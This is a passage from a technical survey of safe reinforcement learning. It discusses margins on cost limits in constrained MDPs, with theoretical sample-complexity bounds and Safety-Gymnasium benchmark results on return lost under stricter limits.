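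For S states, A actions and I constraints, the margin κ is proportional to √(I·S·A·log(SA)/T)/(1 − γ) and must be no more than ζ/2. Because returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the margin reduces the return by at most κ/ζ. With T of order I·S·A·log(SA)/((1 − γ)²ζ²ε²), the final policy is within ε of the best return and violates no constraint in expectation. This expectation is over the randomness of training, so an individual run may still end above the limit. Without the margin, the same order of samples leaves a violation of up to ε.

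They tested the idea on a queue with room for five customers, using 100,000 iterations and 200 independent runs. The average constraint values stayed on the safe side with κ > 0 but not with κ = 0, and the reward was similar. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable constant exists in the formula for κ, so they had to choose its value. They set it to 0.02, which makes κ about 0.0075, or under 4% of the gap. The test shows that a margin this small can be enough.

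In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) work out how much data strict compliance takes when an agent learns by ordinary interaction, without the special simulator. Episodes have H steps, with a reward and a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Their algorithm repeatedly estimates the transition probabilities, adds a bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions, subtracts a bonus from their cost, and solves the resulting problem with a multiplier. Subtracting from the cost encourages exploration but makes policies look safer than they are, and the margin has to make up for that.

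The algorithm sets the margin to κ = ζε/(2H), where ε is the acceptable loss of return. The crude bound on the loss from the margin, κH/ζ, is then ε/2, which leaves the other ε/2 for learning error. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes. If violations of up to ε are acceptable, on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes are enough, and in that case the algorithm trains with a limit slightly above b.

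Enforcing the limit strictly therefore multiplies the data required by H²/ζ². With 1,000 steps per episode and a gap of 17, that factor is about 3,500. A better algorithm cannot avoid this factor in the worst case, because the result matches a lower bound. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) reports the same dependence on 1/(ε²ζ²) for tasks that run indefinitely, with a margin of εζ/32.

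For the same numbers and ε = 1, Liu, Li and Yang's margin is only 0.0085 hazard steps. A margin that small works only after the algorithm has collected enough episodes to reduce its learning error below the margin, so this value is not a recommendation for practice.

Ying and colleagues move closer to practical methods by updating a parameterised policy directly with gradients. They use a fixed margin of order T^(−1/3) for T updates, smaller than the Slater gap. Averaged over the updates, the return is within order T^(−1/3) of the best, and the violation is exactly zero once T is large enough. Halving the margin takes eight times as many updates. If the objective is strongly concave in the occupation measure (ordinary expected return is not), both rates improve to T^(−1/2). The theorem assumes exact gradients, so the rates don't account for the episodes needed to estimate them. Their experiment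 tests only the version without a margin.

### A margin that shrinks during training

A fixed margin requires the designer to decide in advance how long training will last. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) avoid this with a method called OptPess-PrimalDual, whose margin in episode k is

ε_k = 5H²√(S³A) · (log(k/δ′) + 1) / √(k · log(k/δ′)),

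where δ′ is a small number set by the desired confidence. Apart from the logarithms, this falls like 1/√k. The multiplier update adds ε_k to the estimated cost before comparing it with b, so λ rises faster early in training, when the estimates are poor.

The method requires the expected cost of some strictly safe policy, but not the policy itself. With high probability, its total regret (the return lost relative to the best compliant policy, summed over all episodes) is of order H³√(S³AK)/ζ. The total violation stays below a constant no matter how long training continues.

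That constant includes violations from a long unsafe period at the start of training. At first, ε_k is larger than the gap, so the tightened problem has no solution and the proof allows for any violations that occur. The guarantee begins to apply when ε_k falls to half the gap. For a toy problem with 5 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode, a gap of 4 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 530 million episodes before that happens. Practitioners can use the schedule, with a large margin early and a smaller one as estimates improve, but the numerical values are far too cautious to copy.

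### Staying within the limit in every episode

Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm, OptPess-LP, that never violates the limit during learning. It has to start from a specific safe policy, because otherwise it would have to guess which policy to use in the first episode.

The algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state at each step. It raises every estimated cost by an amount that shrinks with the square root of that count. It runs only the known safe policy until the inflated estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and b. After that, it considers every policy with an inflated cost of at most b and solves a linear program to pick the one with the highest optimistic estimate of return.

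The margin here is larger for policies that are more likely to enter rarely visited states. With high probability, no policy the algorithm runs has an expected cost above b, and the regret is again of order H³√(S³AK)/ζ.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reduce that to H^2.5·√(S²AK)/ζ with an algorithm called DOPE+. They too assume a known safe policy and its expected cost, and guarantee no violation in any episode. The bound improves because DOPE+ inflates costs less. Earlier proofs treated every possible future as if it could incur the maximum cost at all H steps, whereas DOPE+ accounts for the variance of future cost, which cannot be large at every step at once. When the gap is a fixed fraction of H, the regret is within a factor of √S of the best possible, up to logarithms.

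The improvement over OptPess-LP is a factor of √(HS), or about 7 in the toy problem. But the new inflation also includes a term of 10,000H²S² times a squared logarithm, divided by the number of visits. In the toy problem, 10,000H²S² is 25 million, so the improvement matters only after a vast amount of data.

| Algorithm | What it needs beforehand | Margin | Return lost | Violation of the expected-cost limit |
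|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-PrimalDual (2021) | Cost of some safe policy | About 1/√k in episode k | H³√(S³AK)/ζ in total | Total bounded by a constant |
| OptPess-LP (2021) | A safe policy and its cost | Set by visit counts | H³√(S³AK)/ζ in total | None in any episode |
| CSPDA (2021) | Slater gap, flexible simulator | Fixed, about 1/√T | At most ε, with T of order 1/(ζ²ε²) | None in expectation, for the averaged policy |
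| PDPG-0, the method of Ying's group (2022) | Slater gap, exact gradients | Fixed, about T^(−1/3) | About T^(−1/3) per update | None on average over updates |
| DOPE+ (2024) | A safe policy and its cost | Set by visit counts | H^2.5·√(S²AK)/ζ in total | None in any episode |

"None in any episode" refers to the expected cost of the policy used in that episode, so no row of the table limits the violation rate.

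### Violations that cancel

The entries for OptPess-PrimalDual and PDPG-0 have a further weakness, because they allow a safe policy to offset an unsafe one. Zhou and colleagues define soft and hard violation. In terms of cost, soft violation sums J_C(π_k) − b over all episodes, including negative values, and sets a negative total to zero. Hard violation sums only the positive values.

The three-policy example shows how much the soft and hard violations can differ. Let b = d = 20, and suppose that after every update the algorithm finds the best policy for the current λ. When λ is a little below 1, the best policy is the moderate one, whose cost of 25 raises λ by 5η. When λ is above 1, the best policy is the slow one, whose cost of 8 lowers λ by 12η. λ therefore stays around 1, and the algorithm uses the moderate policy for 12/17 of the updates. Over 1,000 updates, the soft violation is about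 zero and the hard violation is about 3,500.

A margin does little to reduce the hard violation, because it changes how often the algorithm uses the moderate policy but not the policy itself. With d = 18, the average cost falls to 18, which leaves 2,000 units of slack in the soft violation. But the moderate policy still runs in 10/17 of the updates, at a cost of 25 each time, so the hard violation falls only to about 2,900.

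Real training is less extreme, because a neural network moves gradually between behaviours. Still, Yu and colleagues point out that practitioners see this kind of cancellation, and cite the oscillations Stooke and colleagues measured. Cancellation is harmless for a cost like wheel wear, but not for collisions with people.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish the policy their algorithm returns from the one it executes, which includes random actions to gather data. In their setting, total soft violation can grow like √K for the returned policies, but for the executed policies, the best balance gives growth like K^(3/4). We can therefore infer little about damage during training from a guarantee for the returned policies.

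### The average policy and the last one

Most of these theorems apply to an average over training, but practitioners normally deploy the last network. In the example, the average of the updates at d = 20 is the best possible solution, with a cost of 20 and a return of 17. But training always stops on either the moderate policy or the slow one, and with b = 20 the final policy has a 71% chance of violating the limit.

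Even with the right multiplier, λ = 1, maximising the penalised score cannot single out the mixture with a cost of 20, because the moderate policy, the slow policy and every mixture of them have the same score. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states more generally that the optimal multiplier may be uninformative about the optimal policy.

Liu, Li and Yang deal with this by returning a mixture of all the policies from training. An operator could approximate the mixture by saving networks at regular intervals and choosing one at random before each episode. Averaging the networks' weights instead could produce a policy that behaves like none of them. But the mixture is a poor choice for most robots because it includes early policies, which may be dangerous, and overly cautious policies offset their cost only on average.

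A better remedy is to make the last policy converge. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proposes two algorithms for this. One adds regularisation terms so that the best policy changes smoothly with λ instead of jumping between extremes. The other damps the oscillation with an extra predictive gradient step. In a small random problem with a margin of 0.1, the individual policies of both algorithms eventually stopped violating the original limit. The margin works here because the last policy settles near the tightened limit, leaving only a small, steady error to cover.

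### What changes with neural networks

The theorems with the strongest guarantees depend on counting visits to each state. A robot with continuous sensor readings almost never sees exactly the same state twice, so the counts stay at 0 or 1. The cost inflation in OptPess-LP or DOPE+ would then never shrink, and the algorithm would run its safe policy forever.

Replacing the counts with a parameterised policy weakens the rates. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024) covers both cases for tasks that never end and in which every policy keeps returning to all states. With a finite table of states, a margin that shrinks like √(log t/t) gives zero soft violation and regret of order √T over T steps. For general parameterised policies, regret and violation can both grow like T^(4/5), so halving the average excess can take 32 times as many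 steps.

Some error may also remain no matter how long training lasts. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) includes a zero-violation result for policies built on a fixed set of features. For accuracy ε, the result requires both the estimation error and the bias from the features to be of order ε². More data reduces the estimation error but not the bias. If the bias is too large, a margin that shrinks with training will eventually be too small to cover it, and the proof provides no way to measure the bias.

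Ying and colleagues permit neural networks in principle, but they assume that small changes in the parameters correspond one-to-one to small changes in the occupation measure. Networks with ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs, break this assumption, and the network in their own experiment is one of them. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by a number slightly above one and dividing the weights out of it by the same number changes the parameters slightly but leaves the policy, and therefore the occupation measure, unchanged.

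Even the concavity of V becomes approximate. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match every policy to within ε in each state, solving the dual problem loses at most

(B₀ + λ_ε·B) · ε/(1 − γ),

where B₀ and B are the largest reward and cost per step, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tightened limit. With B₀ = B = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 1 + λ_ε, out of a possible return of 100. Close to c_min, λ_ε can be very large and the bound is again worthless.

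They also admit that common networks cannot represent every policy, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a single bell-shaped distribution over actions. If one good route passes to the left of a hazard and another to the right, such a network cannot take each route half the time, and the average of the two steering commands leads straight into the hazard.

In their navigation experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap between the dual and the true solution vanished when they computed the best path exactly for each λ. It closed more slowly when they used single gradient steps instead. The gap grew when they forced the policy to treat large groups of neighbouring states alike. With the coarsest grouping, the agent failed to learn the task.

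The coin toss needs none of these assumptions. If two saved networks have measured costs of 25 and 8, running each in the right share of episodes gives any average cost in between, and the average return changes linearly with that share. The loss bound therefore still applies to neural networks, with the measured performance of a saved policy in place of V(d). It guarantees only that a mixture this good exists, and a new training run at the lower limit may do worse. If it does, and the requirement concerns average cost, the operator can deploy the mixture instead.

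## Measuring how much reward each cost limit allows

An engineer with a simulator can measure the return–cost frontier for a particular robot by training policies at several trade-offs between reward and cost, then plotting each policy's return against its cost. Theory can bound the frontier's slope but doesn't give its value for that robot.

### Tracing the curve

The first step is to find the two ends of the curve. Training only to minimize cost gives an estimate of c_min. Training only to maximize reward gives the highest cost limit worth considering, since any limit above the resulting policy's cost has no effect.

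Apart from measurement noise, the estimate of c_min can only be too high, because some other policy may have a lower cost than the one training found. Suppose three cost-only runs for the robot that sometimes starts inside a hazard zone end at average costs of 6.2, 6.4 and 11. The estimate is then 6.2, and the run that ended at 11 can be ignored because it trained badly. The engineer should measure the 6.2 policy again on new episodes, because the lowest of several noisy averages tends to be an underestimate. In the benchmark goal tasks, a cost-only run may learn to stand still, so the lowest cost at which the return is still acceptable is more useful than c_min. Finding that cost requires the rest of the curve.

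The points in between come from training on reward minus λ times cost with λ held fixed. Such a run has no limit to overshoot. Wherever it ends, its measured cost and return are one point on the plot. Here is an invented sweep:

| Fixed λ | Average cost | Return | Return lost per unit of cost, from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 27.0 | – |
| 0.15 | 41 | 25.3 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 24 | 21.9 | 0.20 |
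| 1 | 14 | 15.9 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.7 | 1.40 |

A margin of 10 lowers the return by about 2 when b is 41, but by 6, or 27%, when b is 24. Straight lines between the points are valid because an operator can always mix two neighbouring policies across episodes. A point below such a line therefore comes from a run that trained poorly, and the engineer can drop the point or repeat the run.

In this invented table, each λ lies between the frontier's slopes on either side of its row, as theory predicts. That relation often fails in real software. Spoor and colleagues rescale the gradients before weighting them, so their λ doesn't measure return per unit of cost. Even without rescaling, if every reward is multiplied by 10, λ must also be 10 times as large to produce the same policy. It is safer to compute the slope from the plotted points and treat λ as a tuning parameter with no units.

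### Costs that a sweep skips

A sweep over penalty weights can leave large gaps between the costs it finds. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while limiting sin x. With a penalty weight c, the objective becomes cos x + c·sin x, which is lowest at one of the two ends of the interval. For c below 1, the solution is x = π/2, where sin x has its maximum of 1. For c above 1, it is x = 0, where sin x is 0. No weight gives a value of sin x between 0 and 1, although every such value is achievable.

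The cause is a trade-off curve between reward and cost limit that isn't concave everywhere. Choosing randomly among policies at the start of each episode removes the non-concave sections from the true frontier, but a single neural network can't always reproduce such a mixture, so these sections can reappear in practice.

A straight frontier is almost as awkward. Suppose return is 0.2 times cost for all costs from 0 to 100. The best policy then has a cost of 100 when λ = 0.19 and a cost of 0 when λ = 0.21. This may have happened in the first version of the study by Spoor and colleagues, which covered four navigation tasks with the Point robot. They found an almost linear relation between return and cost. Results were also highly sensitive to λ, with high returns at an acceptable cost only near one value. They present the two findings separately, but a straight frontier would produce this sensitivity.

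The engineer can fill a gap in the plot with constrained runs. If λ = 0.4 gives a cost of 60 and λ = 0.5 gives 5, they can train PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits of 20 and 40 and plot the resulting policies at their measured costs.

Constrained runs also guard against a bias in the sweep, because a curve built only from fixed multipliers can understate the reward a limit allows. In the first version of the study, automatic updates of λ matched the best fixed value on the circle and goal tasks but beat it on the button and push tasks. When the multiplier starts near zero, the robot learns to earn reward before the penalty grows, whereas a robot that faces the final penalty from the beginning learns more cautiously and sometimes ends up with less reward.

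### What a full sweep takes

The revised study by Spoor and colleagues, from March 2026, is the most thorough application of this procedure so far. On each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10, each about 21% larger than the one before. They also compared three ways of setting λ at two cost limits per task: the best fixed value, the basic gradient update, and a PID update, which responds to the current excess as well as the running total. With 10 random seeds for every setting, this makes 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each.

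Each run took about 23 CPU core-hours, and the whole study took about 57,000. The sweep for one task took 250 runs and 5,750 core-hours, or nearly four days on a 64-core machine. A real robot taking 20 steps per second would need 20 days for one run, so the procedure is practical only in simulation, and the curve is only as accurate as the simulator.

An engineer choosing one limit needs far less computation. Seven multipliers with three seeds each, plus three cost-only runs, make 24 runs. These take about 550 core-hours, or under nine hours on the same machine. It helps to start with λ at 0.1, 1 and 10, then place the other four values where the cost changes most between neighbours. Three seeds are few, so a second batch of runs should focus on costs around b.

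### Reusing policies and data

Most of the training in a sweep goes to relearning skills that every policy on the curve shares, such as driving to a goal. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *C-MORL*, avoid some of this relearning for problems with several rewards. They train a few policies with fixed weights on the rewards, find the ones in sparsely covered parts of the frontier, and continue training from those, each time maximising one objective while keeping the others above a threshold. They prove that the best solution lies on the frontier if each threshold is at least as high as the next-lower value already found for that objective. For a robot with a cost, the equivalent is to load the policy saved at a cost of 41 and continue training with a limit of 30. In tests with up to nine objectives, their frontiers scored up to 35% higher than those of earlier methods on a standard measure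 of coverage.

In *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026) go further and train the intermediate policies without any new experience. Their method, MAPEX, starts with one specialist per objective, along with its stored experience and its critic, a network that predicts future reward. MAPEX finds a wide gap in the current frontier and sets target weights that point to the middle. It then draws stored actions from both specialists in proportion to those weights, scores each action by the weighted sum of the critics' predictions, and trains a new network to imitate the high-scoring actions.

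On one task, MAPEX and an evolutionary method started from the same specialists, and MAPEX reached a given level of coverage with about a thousandth of the additional samples. But on all five tasks, its coverage was lower than that of the best method trained on both objectives from the start, and on a simulated walker it was less than half as large. None of the five was a safety task. MAPEX can't produce skills that are missing from the stored experience, so a specialist trained only on cost would be a poor source of examples if it had learned to stand still. A specialist trained on reward with a heavy cost penalty would probably work better.

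Another option is to train one network that takes the cost limit as an input, then vary the limit and record the results. In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) collect data at limits of 20, 40 and 60 and test the policy at 13 limits from 10 to 70. Their method, CCPO, learns to predict return and cost as functions of the limit, uses those predictions to compute the best action probabilities for many limits, and trains the network to reproduce them. They compare it with two simpler approaches. One adds the limit to the inputs of an ordinary Lagrangian method. The other trains separate policies at the three limits and takes a weighted combination of the two whose limits are nearest the target.

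| Average excess over the limit | CCPO | Limit as an extra input (SAC-Lagrangian) | Combination of separate policies (TRPO-Lagrangian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 0.6 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Car, circle | 1.6 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| Drone, circle | 0.3 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| Drone, run | 0.2 | 8.7 | 48.0 |
| Ant, run | 3.1 | 8.5 | 0.2 |

CCPO had the smallest excess on every task except the last, where combining separate policies gave a much smaller excess but 5% less reward. The combination did very badly on the drone's run task, where its average excess was 48 with three separately trained policies and still 30 with six.

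Yao and colleagues combine the policies at every step, which can turn two sensible steering commands into a bad one. This failure isn't evidence against choosing between saved policies by coin toss, because that method uses one policy for a whole episode.

An engineer who has no simulator but has logs of earlier operation can train a network on the logs. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains one policy that takes a target cost as input, and the measured cost followed the target closely while staying below it. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a cost penalty with an adaptive weight and reports better trade-offs between reward and cost on a standard set of logged tasks. These policies save training time, but the engineer still has to run them to measure their true cost.

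### The same task at two limits

Spoor and colleagues leave open whether practitioners should train against stricter limits than they need, but their results partly test this. They compared ways of setting λ at two cost limits to find which works best. If we treat the looser limit as the required one, b, and the tighter limit as the one used in training, d, we can also compare results across the limits to test the effect of a margin, though the study was not designed for this.

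With the basic gradient update, the results for four tasks were:

| Task | Training limit | Return | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 25 → 10 | 41.8 → 42.4 | +1% |
| PointGoal1 | 25 → 10 | 22.8 → 6.6 | −71% |
| PointButton1 | 25 → 10 | 5.6 → 0.5 | −91% |
| Hopper (speed limit) | 400 → 25 | about the same | about 0 |

On PointGoal1, the tighter limit reduced cost from 25.5 to 9.1, and return fell by almost exactly one unit for each unit of cost removed. On PointCircle1, a margin of 15 did not reduce return. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the tighter limit allowed a sixteenth of the original cost and return still held up, perhaps because hopping just below the speed limit earns nearly as much reward as hopping just above it.

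So neither the size of the margin nor its share of the limit predicts how much reward is lost. Lowering Hopper's limit by 94% did not harm reward, while lowering PointButton1's by 60% left a robot that hardly presses any buttons. Independent results in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) are consistent with this. With a limit of 20 on six tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 23.5 on the goal task but only 2.6 on the button task and 1.8 on the push task. The paper describes the last two as a performance collapse and recommends a separate limit for each task. Spoor and colleagues also recommend limits task by task, and both of their limits for PointGoal1 are looser than the limit of 10 that reduced reward so much.

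### Task or algorithm

A comparison with standing still suggests that the frontier on PointGoal1 is less steep between cost limits of 10 and 25 than the trained policies' returns imply. A robot that stands still has a return of zero and a cost of about zero. Running the policy trained at 25 in 36% of episodes and standing still in the rest gives an average cost of 9.1 and a return of 8.1. The policy trained at 10 had the same cost and a return of 6.6. On PointButton1, if costs were close to the limits, a similar mixture would have a return of about 2.2, compared with 0.5 for the trained policy.

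The true frontier can't lie below these mixtures, even though nobody would deploy a robot that stays still in most episodes, so part of the measured loss comes from the training. The 1.5-point difference on PointGoal1 could be noise. Much stronger evidence comes from Moghimi and Ávila Pires, whose policies trained on excess cost had a return of 23.3 on the same task at an average cost of 1.9. Their algorithm and training setup were different, so the returns aren't strictly comparable, but a difference that large means that a robot can reach many goals at a cost well under 10, which PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 10 did not learn to do.

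A measured curve therefore depends on both the task and the algorithm. If the sweep uses the same algorithm and training length as the final run, this is the right curve for choosing d, because the engineer will deploy what the algorithm produces. If the curve is steep near b, changing the algorithm or training longer may help more than adjusting the limit by a few units.

### A limit that hardly moved the policy

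Policies trained on PointGoal1 with the PID update of Spoor and colleagues still had an average cost of 27.5 when the limit was set to 10. A practitioner with a required limit of b = 25 would therefore have exceeded it despite leaving a margin of 15.

The gains explain most of this. Lowering d by 15 adds 15 × 0.035 = 0.525 to each basic update of λ. In the PID version, where the gain on the running total is 0.0001, it adds 0.0015. A run of 35 million steps, with 20,000 steps per update, has 1,750 updates. Even if the cost exceeded the limit by an average of 20 over the whole run, the running total would raise λ by only about 3.5. The direct response to an excess of 20 adds another 0.002. The first version of the study used the same gains with a limit of 25, and the cost on the goal task never came down to that limit either.

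The weak gains were not a handicap everywhere. In that first version, Spoor and colleagues counted the share of training steps with a violation after the cost had first reached the limit:

| Task | Basic update | PID update |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 47.3% | limit never reached |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% |

The best return with cost below the limit was also slightly higher with PID on the circle task (47.8 against 47.0) and the push task (3.6 against 3.0), though lower on the button task (4.2 against 5.2). These figures come from a single set of gains, so they are weak evidence about PID updates in general. A margin affects training only through λ, so before running a full sweep of limits, an engineer can train at two of them and check that the measured costs differ by roughly as much as the limits do.

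### Differences between training runs

All these figures are averages over runs that differ only in their random seed. With ten runs at each limit and a standard deviation of s between runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of s × √(2/10), or about 0.45s. A change in return can be distinguished from noise if it is at least twice that. The loss of 16.2 on PointGoal1 meets this threshold unless s is above 18, and the loss of 5.1 on PointButton1 meets it unless s is above 5.7. Spreads that large are implausible when the returns average 22.8 and 5.6. The gain of 0.6 on PointCircle1 meets the threshold only if s is below 0.7, so it is best read as no change.

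With three seeds, the standard error grows to 0.82s. The two big losses would probably still be visible, but an engineer could easily misjudge the slope between neighbouring points. If s is 3 and two policies differ by 5 units of cost, the error in the estimated slope is about 0.5 return per unit of cost, which is larger than two of the four slopes in the invented sweep. Fitting one smooth curve through all the runs makes better use of them than comparing points in pairs.

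Averages also don't show how likely a single deployed run is to exceed the cost limit. On PointGoal1, the average cost at d = 25 was 25.5, so if runs are spread symmetrically around the average, slightly more than half of them end above 25. At d = 10, the average cost was 9.1. If costs are normally distributed across runs, fewer than 5% of runs end above 25 as long as the standard deviation between runs is below 9.7. This lower risk is a benefit of the margin that average return doesn't measure.

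The study reports average costs, not the share of episodes above the limit, so the effect on the violation rate has to be estimated with a model. If cost came from separate 12-step trips through hazards, as in the earlier Poisson example, lowering the average from 25.5 to 9.1 would cut the violation rate from about 36% to 4%. An operator with a 5% requirement might then need most of that margin, and would want to know whether a smaller margin or another algorithm could meet the requirement while losing less than 71% of the return.

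## Setting the margin from estimation error

Finding a margin by sweeping over cost limits takes many training runs, but an engineer can also compute one from the data that a single run collects. During training, the algorithm compares the limit b with an estimate Ĵ of the expected cost J_C, usually the average over the latest batch of episodes. If J_C is at most β above Ĵ, then keeping Ĵ below b − β keeps J_C below b. The margin κ is therefore β, which must be large enough to bound J_C − Ĵ with high probability.

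### The empirical Bernstein margin

Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, take β from the empirical Bernstein inequality. Suppose that a batch has n independent episodes whose costs have a sample standard deviation of s, and that no episode can cost more than R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J_C ≤ Ĵ + s·√(2 log(2/δ)/n) + 7R·log(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

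The term with s covers ordinary sampling error, and the term with R covers high-cost episodes so rare that the batch may contain none.

In the benchmark tasks R is 1,000, because a robot can spend every step of an episode in a hazard. With s = 20 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margins are:

| Episodes in the batch | Term with s | Term with R | Bernstein margin | Student's t margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
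| 20 | 12.1 | 453 | 465 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| 8,000 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

With 100 episodes and b = 25, a margin of 92 puts the training limit at −67, so the formula is useless at that sample size and at the 20 episodes of a typical benchmark batch. With 8,000 episodes, the margin is small enough to use.

The last column uses the usual confidence bound for an average, which assumes that batch averages follow a normal distribution. This bound can fail badly when high costs occur only in rare episodes, even though its margins look much more practical. Suppose a robot gets stuck in a hazard for all 1,000 steps in 2.9% of episodes and has a cost of 0 in the rest. Its expected cost is 29. A batch of 100 episodes has a 5.3% chance of containing no stuck episodes, and then the average and standard deviation are both 0, so the Student's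 t margin is 0 too. Because 5.3% is more than 5%, any margin that holds with 95% confidence for every possible policy must be at least 29 for a batch with no stuck episodes. A better formula could reduce the margin below 92, but not by enough to help an operator with a limit of 25.

Reducing R helps more. If the robot shuts itself down once its episode cost reaches 100, both in training and after deployment, R is 100 and the margin falls to 14.1 for 100 episodes and 2.6 for 1,000. Pooling old batches also increases n, but they come from old policies, so their average may no longer describe the current policy.

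The 95% confidence applies to one batch at a time, so over 500 updates the bound could fail about 25 times. Keeping 95% confidence across all 500 updates together requires δ = 0.0001, which raises the margin for 8,000 episodes from 1.7 to 3.9. The bound also covers only the expected cost, not the violation rate.

### Training with and without the margin

Lim and Yoo tested this kind of margin on CPO with a cost limit of 25, in their own version of the goal task for the Point and Car robots. Their simulator runs thousands of environments at once, and each contributes only ten steps to an update. If all the environments start together, episodes finish only once every 100 updates, and CPO reuses an old cost estimate in between. Policies trained this way ended at average costs of 55.5 for Point and 65.9 for Car.

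Lim and Yoo therefore stagger the starts, so that every batch contains steps from all parts of the 1,000-step episode. They average the cost within each part and add up the averages to estimate the full episode cost at every update. With 2,000 environments and no margin, this change reduced the costs to 27.1 and 28.6. The table shows the results with the margin added, averaged over the last ten updates of eight training runs.

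| Robot | Environments | Return, no margin | Return, with margin | Cost, no margin | Cost, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 2,000 | 14.6 | 7.6 | 27.1 | 13.9 |
| Point | 4,000 | 17.3 | 13.4 | 26.3 | 20.0 |
| Point | 8,000 | 21.2 | 18.8 | 27.0 | 21.2 |
| Car | 2,000 | 25.1 | 18.5 | 28.6 | 14.4 |
| Car | 4,000 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 26.9 | 18.4 |
| Car | 8,000 | 32.2 | 29.6 | 26.5 | 21.1 |

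The margin brought every average cost from above 25 to below it. The loss of return on Point fell from 48% with 2,000 environments to 11% with 8,000, and on Car from 26% to 8%. Larger batches also gave the robot more experience in total, so the fair comparison is within a row. Within each row, removing one unit of cost reduced return by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 units, regardless of the number of environments, so the loss shrank mainly because the margin did, as in the regret proofs.

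These margins are larger than the 1.7 computed for 8,000 full episodes because each environment supplies only ten steps. Lim and Yoo scale each ten-step cost up to a full episode, so a segment spent entirely in a hazard counts as a cost of 1,000. If every segment were entirely inside or entirely outside a hazard, the formula would give a margin of about 11 for Point with 2,000 environments and 5.5 with 8,000. The measured drops in cost were 13.2 and 5.8.

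Short segments still use the data far better than full episodes. The largest of these batches has 80,000 steps, which would make only 80 full episodes, and the formula then gives a margin of about 115 when s = 20. Spreading the same steps over 8,000 environments samples 8,000 different episodes, so if 1% of episodes are disastrous throughout, about 80 of the sampled segments will include a disaster.

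Random sampling error can't fully explain why CPO exceeded the limit without a margin, since it should push the estimate up about as often as down. All six averages were between 26.3 and 28.6, with little variation between runs, which points to a small systematic overshoot. The margin happened to be large enough to cover this overshoot too. An engineer whose algorithm overshoots by more would need to add the overshoot to the margin separately.

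### Which part of the margin did the work

Staggered starts introduce another error because a segment that begins at step 500 starts wherever earlier policies had taken the robot, and the current policy might have taken it somewhere else. Lim and Yoo train a network to estimate how much more or less often the current policy would reach each starting state, then reweight the segments by these estimates. If reweighting raises the estimated cost, they add the increase to the margin, along with an allowance for the sampling error in that increase.

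They then trained the Point robot with each term alone:

| Environments | No margin | Start-state term only | Bernstein term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27.1 | 25.8 | 17.4 | 13.9 |
| 8,000 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| 32,000 | 25.1 | 25.9 | 23.2 | 23.1 |

The Bernstein term accounts for nearly all of the reduction. The start-state term did little by itself, and at 4,000 and 16,000 environments, policies trained with both terms had slightly higher costs than those trained with the Bernstein term alone. The start-state term may matter more in tasks where changing the policy takes the robot to very different places. With 32,000 environments, the full margin reduced return only slightly, from 23.8 to 23.4.

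### When the critic is wrong

Lim and Yoo also tried estimating cost with a critic trained to predict future cost. They averaged its predictions over the batch and applied the same margin formula to those predictions. The resulting policies had these average costs:

| Environments | Point, no margin | Point, with margin | Car, no margin | Car, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 29.6 | 24.5 | 28.8 | 22.2 |
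| 4,000 | 29.6 | 24.6 | 29.9 | 25.8 |
| 8,000 | 27.8 | 26.9 | 29.8 | 26.4 |

With the margin, three of the six averages still exceed 25, and the larger batches did worse. The formula measures how much the average prediction would vary from batch to batch. If the critic underestimates cost everywhere, a larger batch only makes the wrong average more precise. The larger batches may have done worse because the margin happened to be wide enough to cover the critic's error at 2,000 environments but not at 8,000. The evidence that cost rises with batch size is weak, though. Between 2,000 and 8,000 environments, the average cost rose by 2.4 for Point and 4.2 for Car, with standard deviations of about 3 to 4 for both robots.

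A margin for critic-based training therefore needs a term for bias:

d = b − β − B,

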